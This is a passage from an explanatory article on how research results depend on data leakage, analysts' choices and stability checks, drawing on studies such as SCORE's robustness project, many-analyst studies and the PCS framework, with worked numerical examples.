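The effect of real leakage ranges from nothing to enough to overturn a paper's conclusion. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied 20% of the test cases, with their answers, into the training data for eight datasets. The AUC rose by 0.015 on average and by 0.048 on the worst-affected dataset. The three most harmful mistakes in Sharma's experiments, including copying, raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, whereas copying 20% of the test cases in the invented example would have added six points. Real models don't memorise everything, and on several of Sharma's datasets they were nearly perfect even without the copies. Copying helped random forests, which can fit individual records closely, about four times as much as it helped the much simpler logistic regression.

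Some leakage does almost no harm. Researchers often rescale their data, for example by subtracting each column's average, and textbooks warn them to leave the test cases out of that calculation. Sharma and Roth both found that breaking this rule barely changed the scores. Kapoor and Narayanan's list includes papers that prepared training and test data together, so correcting this mistake might hardly change the results of some of the 648 papers.

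Comparisons between published studies can exaggerate the effect of leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 attempts to predict kidney disease. Many models used blood creatinine as a predictor, although doctors use it to diagnose the disease. Studies with high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for studies without leakage. Hossain and colleagues attribute the 15-point gap to leakage, but the studies also used different patients, and several relied on the same small dataset of 400 people. In their own test, adding the diagnostic measurements to four models raised accuracy by between 1 and 8 points, which suggests that differences between the studies account for part of the gap. This test doesn't establish the size of the effect either, because the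 models already scored above 92% without those measurements and had little room to improve.

### What other people can do with a rerun

A successful rerun rules out some simple explanations for a number, such as a typing error in a table or a lost earlier version of the script. Its larger benefit, as the National Academies pointed out, is that other people can look for mistakes in the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. Filling blanks with a column's median did no harm in Sharma's experiments, but a method that uses the outcome to guess the blanks can give the model information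 about the outcome. The fourth paper had used predictors that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression, which is decades old. They say nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

They suggest that authors answer 21 questions about possible leakage whenever they base a scientific claim on a model's performance. Readers can verify the answers only if they can run the analysis. Roth describes a tool by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković that automates some of the checking by tracing test records through a notebook's code to see whether they reach the training step, with a precision of 93%. But tracing records through code can't reveal that creatinine is part of the definition of kidney disease, so someone who knows medicine has to check the list of predictors.

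## How much do findings depend on the analyst's choices?

Even if an analyst's code is correct and no test data has leaked, another competent analyst might have made different choices and got a different result. Researchers measure this by giving many analysts the same data and question. SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), did this for 100 published papers. About three quarters of the new analyses reached the original conclusion, but only about a third found an effect of nearly the same size.

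### How SCORE tested robustness

Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each paper, always a statistically significant effect in a stated direction. At least five people independently reanalysed each claim. The 457 people who took part carried out 504 reanalyses, choosing the papers closest to their expertise. They had the original article as well as the data.

SCORE had already reproduced the original result for 91 of these papers and hadn't attempted the other nine. It dropped any paper whose result failed to reproduce. The disagreements therefore mostly involved computationally reproducible findings.

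Each reanalyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to give a single verdict on whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one number to compare with a number in the paper. If the paper contained several results for the same claim, the organisers singled one out with instructions, such as not to exclude anyone. The organisers never prescribed a statistical method.

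The reanalysts used different statistical tests, so Aczel and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Cohen's d wherever they could. It expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance between an individual and the average:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If one class averages 75 on an exam, another averages 70, and the standard deviation within each class is 10, then d is 0.5.

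Before the study began, the organisers decided that a reanalysis would count as matching the original if its d was within 0.05 of the original's, which is half a point in the exam example. Of the 396 reanalyses they could compare, 34% met this standard, and 57% came within 0.20. The wider margin is quite lenient, since for the median original effect of 0.43 it includes anything from 0.23 to 0.63.

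Even the narrow margin is lenient when an effect is small. Suppose each patient in the phone-call study counts as 1 if they came back and 0 if they didn't. The standard deviation is then about a third, so the first analyst's gap of three percentage points is a d of about 0.09, and the second analyst's gap of 1.6 points is a d of about 0.05. These two results would match, although the first is nearly twice the second. Aczel and colleagues also tried margins of 5% to 20% of the original effect, under which these two results would not match, and found that the share of robust studies barely changed.

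### Same conclusion, different size

The reanalysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper much more often than they reached the same estimate. In 74% of reanalyses, they concluded that the data supported the claim. In 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found an effect in the opposite direction. So another analyst will seldom reverse a published finding, but will quite often fail to confirm it. Some of these failures may reflect small differences, since two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

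Every reanalyst supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. (The 34% of reanalyses that matched within 0.05 is a separate measure.) If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure of 34% suggests that disagreement was concentrated in some of the papers. A reader who sees only the original analysis can't tell whether a paper is one of them.

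The new effects also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Both analyses used the same sample, so a lucky sample can't explain this drop, though it may explain some of the shrinkage in SCORE's replications. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. SCORE also chose only significant results, which probably contributed to the drop because it favours analyses that produce large estimates.

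### Where analysts disagreed most

Results from experiments were more robust than results from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues report this difference on three measures in the published version of their paper.

| | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses within 0.05 of the original effect | 44% | 28% |
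| Reanalyses with the same conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 47% | 27% |

One likely reason is that an experiment leaves the analyst fewer choices. If a hospital chose at random which patients to phone, an analyst could simply compare the two groups. With ordinary records, she also has to decide which differences between the patients to adjust for, and how. But the comparison between study types covers only 36 experiments and 64 observational studies, and Aczel and colleagues present the difference as a hypothesis for others to test. They saw no large differences between economics, political science and psychology.

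Larger samples didn't help, as the reanalyses that matched the original effect had almost the same distribution of sample sizes as those that didn't. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but leaves the analyst's choices open. In the phone-call study, sampling error puts the gap between about zero and six points, and how the analyst handles the 200 patients with no follow-up record changes it by 1.4. With 100 times as many patients, the range from sampling error would shrink to between about 2.7 and 3.3 points. If the same proportion had no follow-up record, counting them would still cut the gap to 1.6, far below that range.

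Aczel and colleagues also doubt that publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data (preregistration) would greatly reduce the differences between analysts, because two careful researchers could register different plans.

### Earlier studies with many analysts

In the first study of this kind, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. The teams used 29 different models, and their results ranged from a modest effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other. Later studies were larger. Menkveld and colleagues recruited 164 teams in finance and called the variation between them "nonstandard errors", after the standard error, which measures variation from sampling. In ecology and evolutionary biology, *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of an earlier experiment.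 Rewolinski and Yu cite it as evidence that qualified teams can reach different conclusions through reasonable choices.

The closest examination of analysts' decisions is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). Seventy-three teams used data from a survey covering 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams submitted their plans before running their models, and the organisers promised them authorship whatever they found, so they had little reason to chase a particular result.

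Of the 1,253 estimates, a little more than half were not statistically different from zero. About a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said the data couldn't test it. (The article gives the supporters' share as 28.5%, but 23 out of 89 is 25.8%.)

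Breznau and colleagues then tried to find which choices had caused the differences. They identified 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure attitudes, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. No two models were identical. Yet *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study with many analysts in epidemiology, reports that about 95% of the variation in the teams' results remained unexplained. It also gives an example of a choice that has little to do with the data. Only two of its analysts used a particular kind of regression to estimate relative risk, and both worked at the same institute.

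### Nineteen versions of the same records

Data cleaning alone can change a result a lot, as it did with records of children with head injuries. Rewolinski and Yu applied one fixed decision rule to 19 versions of these records, each cleaned by a different student of theirs. The rule recommends a CT scan, a detailed X-ray of the head, if a child shows signs of an altered mental state or of a particular kind of skull fracture (the kind depends on the child's age). It uses only a few variables, which all 19 students had kept.

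A false negative is a child with a serious brain injury whom the rule would not send for a scan. The false negative rate ranged from 0.05% in one student's version of the records to 0.38% in another's. The rule was the same each time, so the difference came from how the students handled missing and contradictory entries and which patients they dropped.

Rewolinski and Yu give no formula for the false negative rate, so it is unclear what these percentages are percentages of. The term normally means the share of injured children whom the rule misses, but that definition doesn't fit their numbers. If there were fewer than about 2,000 injured children, missing even one would give a rate above 0.05%. Rewolinski and Yu write that about 5% of CT scans find injuries, so even if doctors had scanned all 43,000 children, they would have found only about 2,150 injuries, and the rule is meant to catch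 just the serious ones, which need treatment such as surgery.

More likely, the rates are shares of all the children in each dataset, or of all the children who would not be scanned under the rule. If they are shares of all the children, rates of 0.05% and 0.38% would mean about 20 and 160 missed injuries among 43,000 children, though some students' datasets were smaller. A doctor would need to know which definition applies, because a rule that missed 0.38% of injured children would be excellent, but one that missed 160 children might be missing a large share of the serious injuries.

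Rewolinski and Yu compared this spread with the variation from sampling. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's dataset and applied the rule to every sample. The two kinds of variation were of the same order of magnitude, but the rates varied more among the 19 students than among the bootstrap samples from any one student's data, partly because a few students' rates were far from the rest.

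Rewolinski and Yu also ran a test in which the students' choice of variables could make a difference. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns a set of predictors into a probability, to 70% of each dataset and tested it on the other 30%. The model recommended a scan if the probability of a serious injury was above 1 in 313, the estimated risk that a head scan will eventually give a child cancer. For 14 of the 19 datasets, the interquartile range of the false negative rates (the width of the middle half of the values) was larger among the students than among the bootstrap samples.

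The logistic regression is better evidence of broad disagreement, because a few extreme values hardly affect an interquartile range. But it also reflects Rewolinski and Yu's choices as well as the students', because the model can't handle missing values and they had to clean four of the datasets further.

Both results also depend on the size of the dataset. With only 400 children, the variation from sampling would have been much larger, and the students' choices would have seemed less important by comparison. Only 19 of the 57 students on the course gave permission to use their work, and the other 38 might have agreed with one another more or less than these 19 did.

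### Were the analysts answering the same question?

Some critics argue that studies with many analysts exaggerate disagreement because the analysts aren't all answering the same question. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data on football referees and found that the question was unclear and that teams had interpreted it in different ways (four, according to the epidemiologists' summary). For example, one analyst might ask whether referees penalise darker-skinned players more often, and another whether they do so when the players commit the same fouls. Both could be right and report different numbers. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question and reasoned carefully about cause and effect, the results varied only within a narrow range.

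They conclude that social scientists need to specify their "estimands", the exact quantities they want to estimate. They still support studies with many analysts, and a later paper of theirs recommends how best to run them, according to *New Publication*, an announcement from their university, LMU Munich.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The study's teams had at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas as different as pensions, jobs and housing. They were testing several hypotheses, so it would have been remarkable if their results hadn't varied. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister et al., 2024) compares studies of this kind but leaves out the immigration study, because its teams reported several results for the same hypothesis and it wasn't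 clear which one to use.

Engzell adds that much of the variation was between models from the same team. The paper that the teams started from reported 174 estimates, some negative, some positive and some close to zero, so its readers could already see the spread. Its results mostly failed to support the hypothesis, and most of the new estimates were also close to zero. Engzell thinks this may well count as a successful replication. He also doubts that survey data like these can show whether immigration causes a change in attitudes at all.

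In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) say they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a broad hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than find the best possible test. They report that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation in the estimates, which they consider enough to matter because the teams' conclusions differed so widely. They say it is still unknown whether more precise questions would remove most of the disagreement.

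Engzell is right about the estimates. If 11.2% of the variation was between teams, nearly 89% was between models from the same team, and readers can see that variation when a team publishes all its models. But the argument is weaker for the conclusions, because a newspaper or government department usually takes one conclusion from a paper, and here that conclusion would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

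Aczel and colleagues took more care to avoid this problem. They dropped claims that they couldn't link to one specific test in the paper, and they gave every reanalyst the full article for context. But they still worded the claims as general ideas, such as that earlier violent conflict between countries increases "the salience of the proliferation threat", which an analyst could measure in several ways. They accept that vague hypotheses probably caused some of the disagreement, but they could not test how much.

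The head-injury study is much less open to this criticism. Rewolinski and Yu chose the outcome, the rule and the measure of error, so the students couldn't disagree about those. The phone-call study is also much less open to it. Both analysts want to know how a call affects readmission within 30 days, and even with a more precise question, they wouldn't know what happened to the 200 patients without follow-up records. Precise questions can remove some disagreements between analysts, but not those about facts missing from the data.

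### Did some analysts make mistakes?

Some of the disagreement surely came from bad analyses, and it would also be less worrying if most of it did. In the immigration study, the organisers couldn't reproduce certain teams' results because the code contained mistakes or didn't match the intended model. Some of those teams' results and conclusions changed once they learned of the problems.

The evidence on whether results depend on analysts' skill is mixed. The epidemiologists cite a reanalysis of the football study in which teams whose methods their peers had more confidence in got more similar results. Breznau and colleagues, however, found no significant link between a team's results and its expertise in the subject or methods, or its attitudes to immigration. In SCORE's study, people who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original effect, though most participants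 rated themselves highly.

Aczel and colleagues also had other volunteers review the reanalyses. These reviewers judged whether the choices were within the range that researchers in the field would accept and whether the conclusion followed from the results. Their ratings give no support to the idea that poor analyses caused the disagreement, since the higher-rated reanalyses did not agree with the original papers more often. Of the reanalyses rated acceptable and of medium quality, 84% reached the original conclusion, compared with 73% of those rated acceptable and of high quality. These figures include only reanalyses that at least two reviewers had rated the same, 25 in the medium group and 74 in the high group, so the gap could easily be chance.

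However, the reviewers worked from descriptions of the methods and results, and didn't check whether the code implemented the methods correctly. They could notice an impossible sample size, but probably not a line of code that dropped the wrong patients. Economists and political scientists often find errors in published code, so some of the 26% of reanalyses that didn't support the original conclusion probably contain errors too. The mistake could also be in the original paper, in which case a reanalyst who disagreed with it would be right.

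Other features of SCORE's study could have raised or lowered the agreement. The reanalysts had read the original article, which may have drawn them towards its methods, but researchers also like to report something new, which may have pushed some of them away. Five people can't cover all the reasonable analyses of a dataset, so the full range of results is probably wider than the one they found. The organisers stopped at five because they judged that they could recruit at most 500 analysts, a limit that matters less when AI agents do the reanalyses.

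Repeating the competing analyses on new data would show more about why they disagree. Aczel and colleagues imagine a claim that one analysis supports and another doesn't. If the analyses disagree in the same way across several new datasets, the choice between them is part of the explanation, and researchers should find out why it matters. If the disagreement appears in some datasets and not others, with no pattern, researchers can learn little about the claim from that choice. Suppose several other hospitals also have patients with no follow-up records. If counting those patients as healthy roughly halves the effect of a phone call at every hospital, somebody should find out what happened to them.

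## How does a stability check work?

A stability check measures how much a result changes when an analyst makes reasonable changes, called perturbations, to the data, the cleaning or the model. SCORE recruited at least five people to reanalyse each claim, but a single analyst can write a program that runs hundreds of alternative analyses. The drawback is that one person then decides which alternatives are reasonable.

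### The three principles

The PCS framework combines stability with two other requirements. One is predictability, which means an analyst tests each model on data that wasn't used to train it and interprets the model only if it predicts well. For Yu and Kumbier, the minimum test uses held-out records from the same time and conditions as the training data. A harder test uses records from elsewhere, for example by training a model on residents of one city and testing it on residents of another.

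Yu and Kumbier mostly use "computability" in a narrow sense, to mean that a computer can finish the calculations. A biologist with measurements of 1,000 genes can examine all 499,500 pairs, but there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five genes. If she limits her search, she should record her reason and how the limit may affect her conclusions. Stability checks also need computing power, because she has to rerun the analysis for every perturbation.

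The stability principle applies to every stage of the data science life cycle, starting with the wording of the question. Rewolinski and Yu call the framework common sense and compare it to combining the opinions of good doctors about a serious illness. The prediction check corresponds to choosing the good doctors, and the stability check corresponds to finding what they agree on.

### The formal account

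Yu and Kumbier call the result of interest the target and write it as T(D, λ), where D is a dataset and λ is a model. The target could be a number, a prediction or a list of important genes. The analyst chooses a set of perturbed datasets, **D**, and a set of models, Λ. The perturbed datasets can differ in how the analyst cleaned them, in which records a bootstrap sample included, or both.

A prediction check then removes the models that predict badly. The analyst measures each model's error on data it hasn't seen and keeps only those with an error below a threshold, τ:

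Λ* = {λ in Λ : error of λ < τ}

The analyst could set the threshold at the error of a method the field already accepts, or slightly above the error of the best model. If the goal is prediction, the analyst should save the held-out data for the final score and use cross-validation for this step. Cross-validation splits the remaining data into blocks and tests a model on each block after training it on the others.

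Next, the analyst calculates the target for every combination of a perturbed dataset and a surviving model:

{T(D, λ) : D in **D**, λ in Λ*}

Yu and Kumbier call this collection of results the target's distribution. Finally, a stability metric summarises the distribution. If the target is a list of genes, the metric could be the share of lists that include a particular gene. If the target is a single number, the metric could be the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Such a range needs calibration before anyone can rely on it to contain a stated share of new observations.

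### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know which genes predict whether a cancer will return within five years. Two laboratories have measured 1,000 genes in tumours from 400 patients. The team fits its models to data from 300 patients and holds out the other 100. It wants to identify the 20 genes that a model relies on most.

The laboratories' machines may not give identical readings, so the team has to put the measurements on a common scale. It tries both scaling all the readings together and scaling each laboratory's readings separately. It also tries three models: a logistic regression with a penalty that leaves only 20 genes, a single decision tree, and a random forest, which averages many trees. It then draws 100 bootstrap samples of the patients. With two scaling methods, three models and 100 samples, the team runs 600 fits.

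The team sets τ at 30%, which is the error of a scoring system that doctors already use. The regression and the random forest are wrong about roughly 23% of the held-out patients under either cleaning rule, but the single tree is wrong about 37%. Removing the tree leaves 400 fits. (In practice, the team could run this check first and save itself 200 fits.)

| | Readings scaled together | Readings scaled separately | All fits |
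|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A selected | 195 of 200 | 193 of 200 | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Gene B selected | 192 of 200 (96%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |

The result for gene A changes little with the cleaning rule or the choice between the two good models, so gene A is a sensible candidate for a laboratory experiment. It might have looked much weaker without the prediction check. If the single tree had selected gene A in only 50 of its 200 fits, the overall share would have been 73%, and the drop would have come entirely from a model that predicts worse than the doctors' existing system.

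But the 97% is not the probability that gene A matters. All 400 fits use the same 300 patients, so if gene A is linked to returning cancers in this group by chance, most of the bootstrap samples will show the same link. The held-out patients don't rule this out, because they test a model's overall predictions, not each gene separately. Gene A could also be active alongside another gene that causes the cancer to return. Yu and Kumbier say that predictability and stability can suggest which experiments to run but can't replace them.

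The overall figure of 62% for gene B is misleading because it doesn't describe either cleaning rule. One possible explanation is that one laboratory received more advanced cancers and its machine reads gene B too high. Gene B would then indicate which laboratory measured the tumour, and separate scaling would remove that information. But if gene B really is more active in advanced cancers, separate scaling would remove part of a true effect. More bootstrap samples can't show which explanation is right. The team should report that gene B depends on the scaling, and it could send pieces of the same tumours to both laboratories to see whether the readings differ.

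The example also shows that a summary can hide instability. If the team accepted any gene that appeared in more than half of all fits, gene B would pass. If the team required a gene to appear in more than half of the fits under each cleaning rule, gene B would fail. Yu and Kumbier note that requiring stability under every perturbation guards better against false discoveries, but they leave the choice to the analyst, who has to justify it. Rewolinski and Yu recommend choosing the stability metric beforehand, as analysts already do with accuracy measures.

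A team that finds its target unstable may be tempted to try other targets until one looks stable. Yu and Kumbier warn that this can produce a result that fits only the data at hand. They suggest finding stable targets in the training data and then evaluating them on held-out data, or collecting new data first.

### What to change at each stage

The model is usually the easiest stage to perturb, but choices at the other stages can matter just as much. These examples come mostly from Yu and Kumbier and from Rewolinski and Yu.

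| Stage | Possible perturbation | What a changed result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question and data collection | Translate the question into data in another way, or use a Japanese health database instead of a British one | The finding depends on a definition or applies to one population |
| Cleaning and exploration | Fill in missing values instead of dropping records, or scale the measurements differently | A few doubtful records or a technical adjustment produce the finding |
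| Search for groups | Use another grouping method, or repeat the search on random subsets | The groups come from the method and not from the patients |
| Modelling | Draw bootstrap samples, change the random seed, or replace one type of model with another | The finding depends on which records were in the sample or on how one algorithm works |
| Evaluation | Use another measure of error, or compare rates as well as raw counts | One method looks better only on the measure the analyst chose |
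| Communication | Draw the same results as a different kind of chart | A visible pattern comes from the way the chart is drawn |

A common measure of the stability of groups is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two groups share divided by the number who are in at least one of them. If two runs each produce a group of 90 patients and 80 patients are in both groups, then 100 patients are in at least one, and the similarity is 80/100, or 0.8.

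Rewolinski and Yu also suggest a check on the evaluators. The analyst can hide the names of competing methods while comparing their results, or mix fake versions of a result with the real one and see whether experts can tell which is real. If the experts find the fakes just as convincing, their approval of the real result is weak evidence for it.

The right perturbation also depends on how the data arose. An ordinary bootstrap suits data from unrelated patients. It would be a bad choice for hourly readings from a single patient, because drawing the hours separately would destroy their order. For such data, analysts can use a block bootstrap, which draws whole stretches of consecutive readings.

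### Dropping the most influential records

The bootstrap resamples the data at random to show how much a result would typically vary. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) instead examines the worst case by looking for the smallest number of records whose removal would reverse a conclusion.

Trying every possible set of records would take far too long. There are more than a billion ways to drop four records out of 400, and at one second each the reruns would take over 33 years. Broderick and her co-authors avoid this with an approximation. They give every record a weight of 1, so that dropping a record means reducing its weight to 0. Then they calculate how quickly the result would change if the weight fell slightly, and assume that it would keep changing at the same rate all the way to 0. This rate is the record's influence score, and the approximation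 is:

new result ≈ original result − sum of the dropped records' influence scores

The computer sorts the records by score and drops the most influential first, until the formula predicts that the conclusion will reverse. The analyst then reruns the original analysis once without those records. If the conclusion reverses, the rerun proves that dropping so few records is enough to reverse it. If it doesn't, dropping some other small set might still reverse it.

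The stability check for the study of nurses' phone calls can be done by hand. Of the 1,000 patients who got no call, 150 came back, compared with 120 of the 1,000 who got one. The most influential records are those of patients who got no call and came back. Each has an influence score of (1 − 0.15) / 1,000, or 0.085 percentage points. The gap between the groups is 3 percentage points, and 3 / 0.085 is about 35.3, so the formula predicts that dropping 36 of these patients will reverse the result. The exact number is 35, since 115 out of 965 is 11.9%, just below the 12% among patients who got a call.

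Those 35 patients are only 1.75% of the sample. A bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the records, but it drops them at random, so only about one sample in 40 would reverse the direction of the result.

A larger study wouldn't solve the problem. With 100 times as many patients and the same rates, dropping the right 1.7% of them would still reverse the result. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, a ratio that doesn't improve as the sample grows, even though standard errors shrink. They could even reverse results in simulated data that had no errors or strange values, as long as the noise was large enough.

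One of Broderick and colleagues' real examples is a trial in Mexico that expanded access to small loans. It covered about 16,500 households and estimated that the loans reduced business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. The approximation identified one household with a score of 4.95. When they removed it, the estimate changed to a gain of $0.40 and the standard error fell to $3.19, so that household's profit must have been extremely unusual.

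The original estimate was too uncertain to show whether profits rose or fell, so the change in sign alone isn't very surprising. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed the estimate to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, and a reader who saw only that result would conclude that the loans worked.

Broderick and colleagues point out that real studies lose records in ways that aren't random, and that the people affected by a policy always differ somewhat from the people in the study. A stability check is therefore useful even though no sensible analyst would delete 35 patients from the hospital's records because they came back. The phone-call study has no follow-up records for 200 patients, nearly six times the number whose removal would reverse its result. Broderick and colleagues recommend applying such results to other populations more carefully, rather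 than discarding them. They also found results that survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to studies of gene activity. It points out that the approximation becomes less accurate as more records are dropped. This is a minor drawback, because if reversing a finding requires dropping a large part of the data, an analyst has little reason to worry about this kind of fragility.

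### Which perturbations are reasonable?

Yu and Kumbier consider a perturbation appropriate if it is well justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose. A perturbed dataset should imitate one that the researchers could have obtained. This definition rules out clear mistakes, such as shuffling the hourly readings, but leaves many choices open.

One objection is that these choices are subjective. An analyst who wants a result to look stable can leave out the perturbations that would change it. If the cancer team had tried only the joint scaling, it could have reported that gene B appeared in 96% of fits.

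Including too many perturbations can be just as misleading. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) warns that bad specifications can swamp good ones. A specification is one complete set of choices that takes an analysis from raw data to an estimate. An analysis with five choices and two options for each has 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for every choice, only one of the 32, or 3%, makes all the right choices. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%.

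Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation increases depression with a true effect of 0.20. An analyst of these data can't observe inflammation directly and has to rely on four blood measurements, one of them poor. Del Giudice and Gangestad combined 19 ways of using these measurements, 16 sets of other variables to adjust for and four rules for extreme values. The median estimate across the resulting 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so an analyst who trusted it would have concluded that inflammation had almost no effect.

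Much of the distortion came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because their tiredness must have another cause. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative relationship between inflammation and depression that hides the real, positive one. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the six specifications they could justify, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, still below 0.20 because the blood measurements reflect inflammation imperfectly.

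A prediction check wouldn't have caught this mistake. Fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression in the simulated data, so models that include it predict depression much better. A strict threshold for predictive accuracy could keep the misleading specifications and remove the six good ones. Predicting an outcome is a different task from estimating what causes it, and Rewolinski and Yu acknowledge that work on PCS has so far focused on prediction.

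Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend deciding in advance whether the options for each choice are equivalent, clearly unequal, or uncertain. Analysts should combine results only across equivalent options, drop the inferior options, and report results separately when they don't know which option is better. The two scaling rules in the cancer study are an uncertain case, which is another reason not to average gene B's 96% and 28%.

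This advice is good, but researchers may not have the knowledge it requires. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew that fatigue was a consequence of depression because they had written the simulation. They also tried the opposite assumption, that fatigue causes depression, and adjusted for fatigue in all six specifications. The estimates then ranged from −0.04 to 0.01. Under each assumption, the estimates agreed closely with one another, so agreement among a few carefully chosen specifications doesn't show that the assumption behind them is true.

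### Disputes about real data

Running more specifications doesn't necessarily settle an argument. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined the link between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology in three large datasets and concluded that it was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own set of specifications on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman write in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that such arguments often come down to what to include.

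Del Giudice and Gangestad object that Orben and Przybylski measured well-being with thousands of combinations of questions as well as with the full questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal and the rest was noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question from it would have a reliability of only 0.14. Such noise tends to make a link look weaker than it is. Specifications based on one or two questions should therefore count less than those based on all 25, though this doesn't prove that Twenge is right.

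*Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) varied the analyses behind four topics, including democratisation and welfare spending. The results depended mainly on which cases researchers included and how they measured the outcome, and less on which variables they adjusted for. This remained true without the problematic specifications and the models that predicted poorly.

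Katrin Auspurg, who had also criticised the study of football referees, replied that billions of regressions are a worse test than a few thoughtful models. According to a notice from her department, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), she showed that unjustified models can greatly exaggerate uncertainty, and that choosing models by how well they fit can also mislead. Rohrer and colleagues report that, in her reanalysis, much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once she had specified a precise question.

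In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers disagree about which modeling choices are justified. For example, some would test a theory of welfare spending on all the wealthy OECD countries, and others only on Western Europe. Ganslmeier and Vlandas add that even among the models Auspurg considers justified, more than 65% showed no statistically significant link between union membership and social spending.

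That figure isn't conclusive, since a result can be insignificant just because the data are noisy. If Auspurg's models all gave similar estimates with wide margins of error, the finding would be uncertain but wouldn't depend much on the analyst's choices. Ganslmeier and Vlandas have a stronger point about the countries. If a theory holds for one reasonable group of countries but not for another, the difference needs an explanation, and an analyst who considers only one group will never discover it.

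### Giving reasons

Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbations is subjective, but reply that ordinary statistics has the same problem. A standard confidence interval assumes that the data came from a particular probability model, and analysts often do little to justify that assumption. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the choices in PCS any less subjective.

The better part of their reply is that analysts should publish a reason for every perturbation, so that other people can challenge it. They propose a notebook with sections on the question, data collection and storage, cleaning, exploration, modelling with its stability checks, and interpretation. The cancer team would explain in the cleaning section why both ways of scaling were defensible, and in the modelling section why it required an error below 30%. A reader who knew that one laboratory had replaced its machine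 halfway through the study could then point out that the team should have scaled the two periods separately.

Publishing the data without such a record isn't enough. The researchers who collected the data on children with head injuries released it with detailed documentation and the entry forms, but they didn't publish their code for cleaning and modelling. Rewolinski and Yu say this makes the researchers' judgment calls at those stages hard to evaluate.

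With a notebook, people can move from a general complaint about subjectivity to a specific argument, such as one about a single laboratory's machine, and try to resolve it with evidence. Reviewers may still not read the notebook, and it can't settle disagreements between experts.

### Multiverse analysis and preregistration

Multiverse analysis means running many reasonable specifications and reporting all their results. Gelman and three other researchers introduced the term in 2016. Yu and Kumbier developed the stability principle independently but say it naturally leads to the same style of analysis. PCS adds the prediction check and usually combines different specifications with bootstrap samples. Its purpose also differs somewhat, since Yu and Kumbier want analysts to interpret only conclusions that hold across good models.

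*Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), shows how quickly specifications multiply. Three ways of measuring something, two of processing the data, three models and two methods of estimation make 36 specifications. Some of these may be bad even though each choice is fine by itself. For example, an analyst could defend a strict rule for removing extreme values, or a complex model, but in a small study the rule might leave too little data for the model. *Multicurious* therefore recommends judging whole specifications as well as the separate choices.

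They also distinguish defensible specifications from equivalent ones. Psychologists often score a memory test by the percentage of correct answers, and they also use a measure that corrects for a person's tendency to say yes. Reviewers would accept either, but the two measure different things. Someone who wants to know why published studies disagree should include both, because researchers use both, but someone estimating one particular ability should choose between them.

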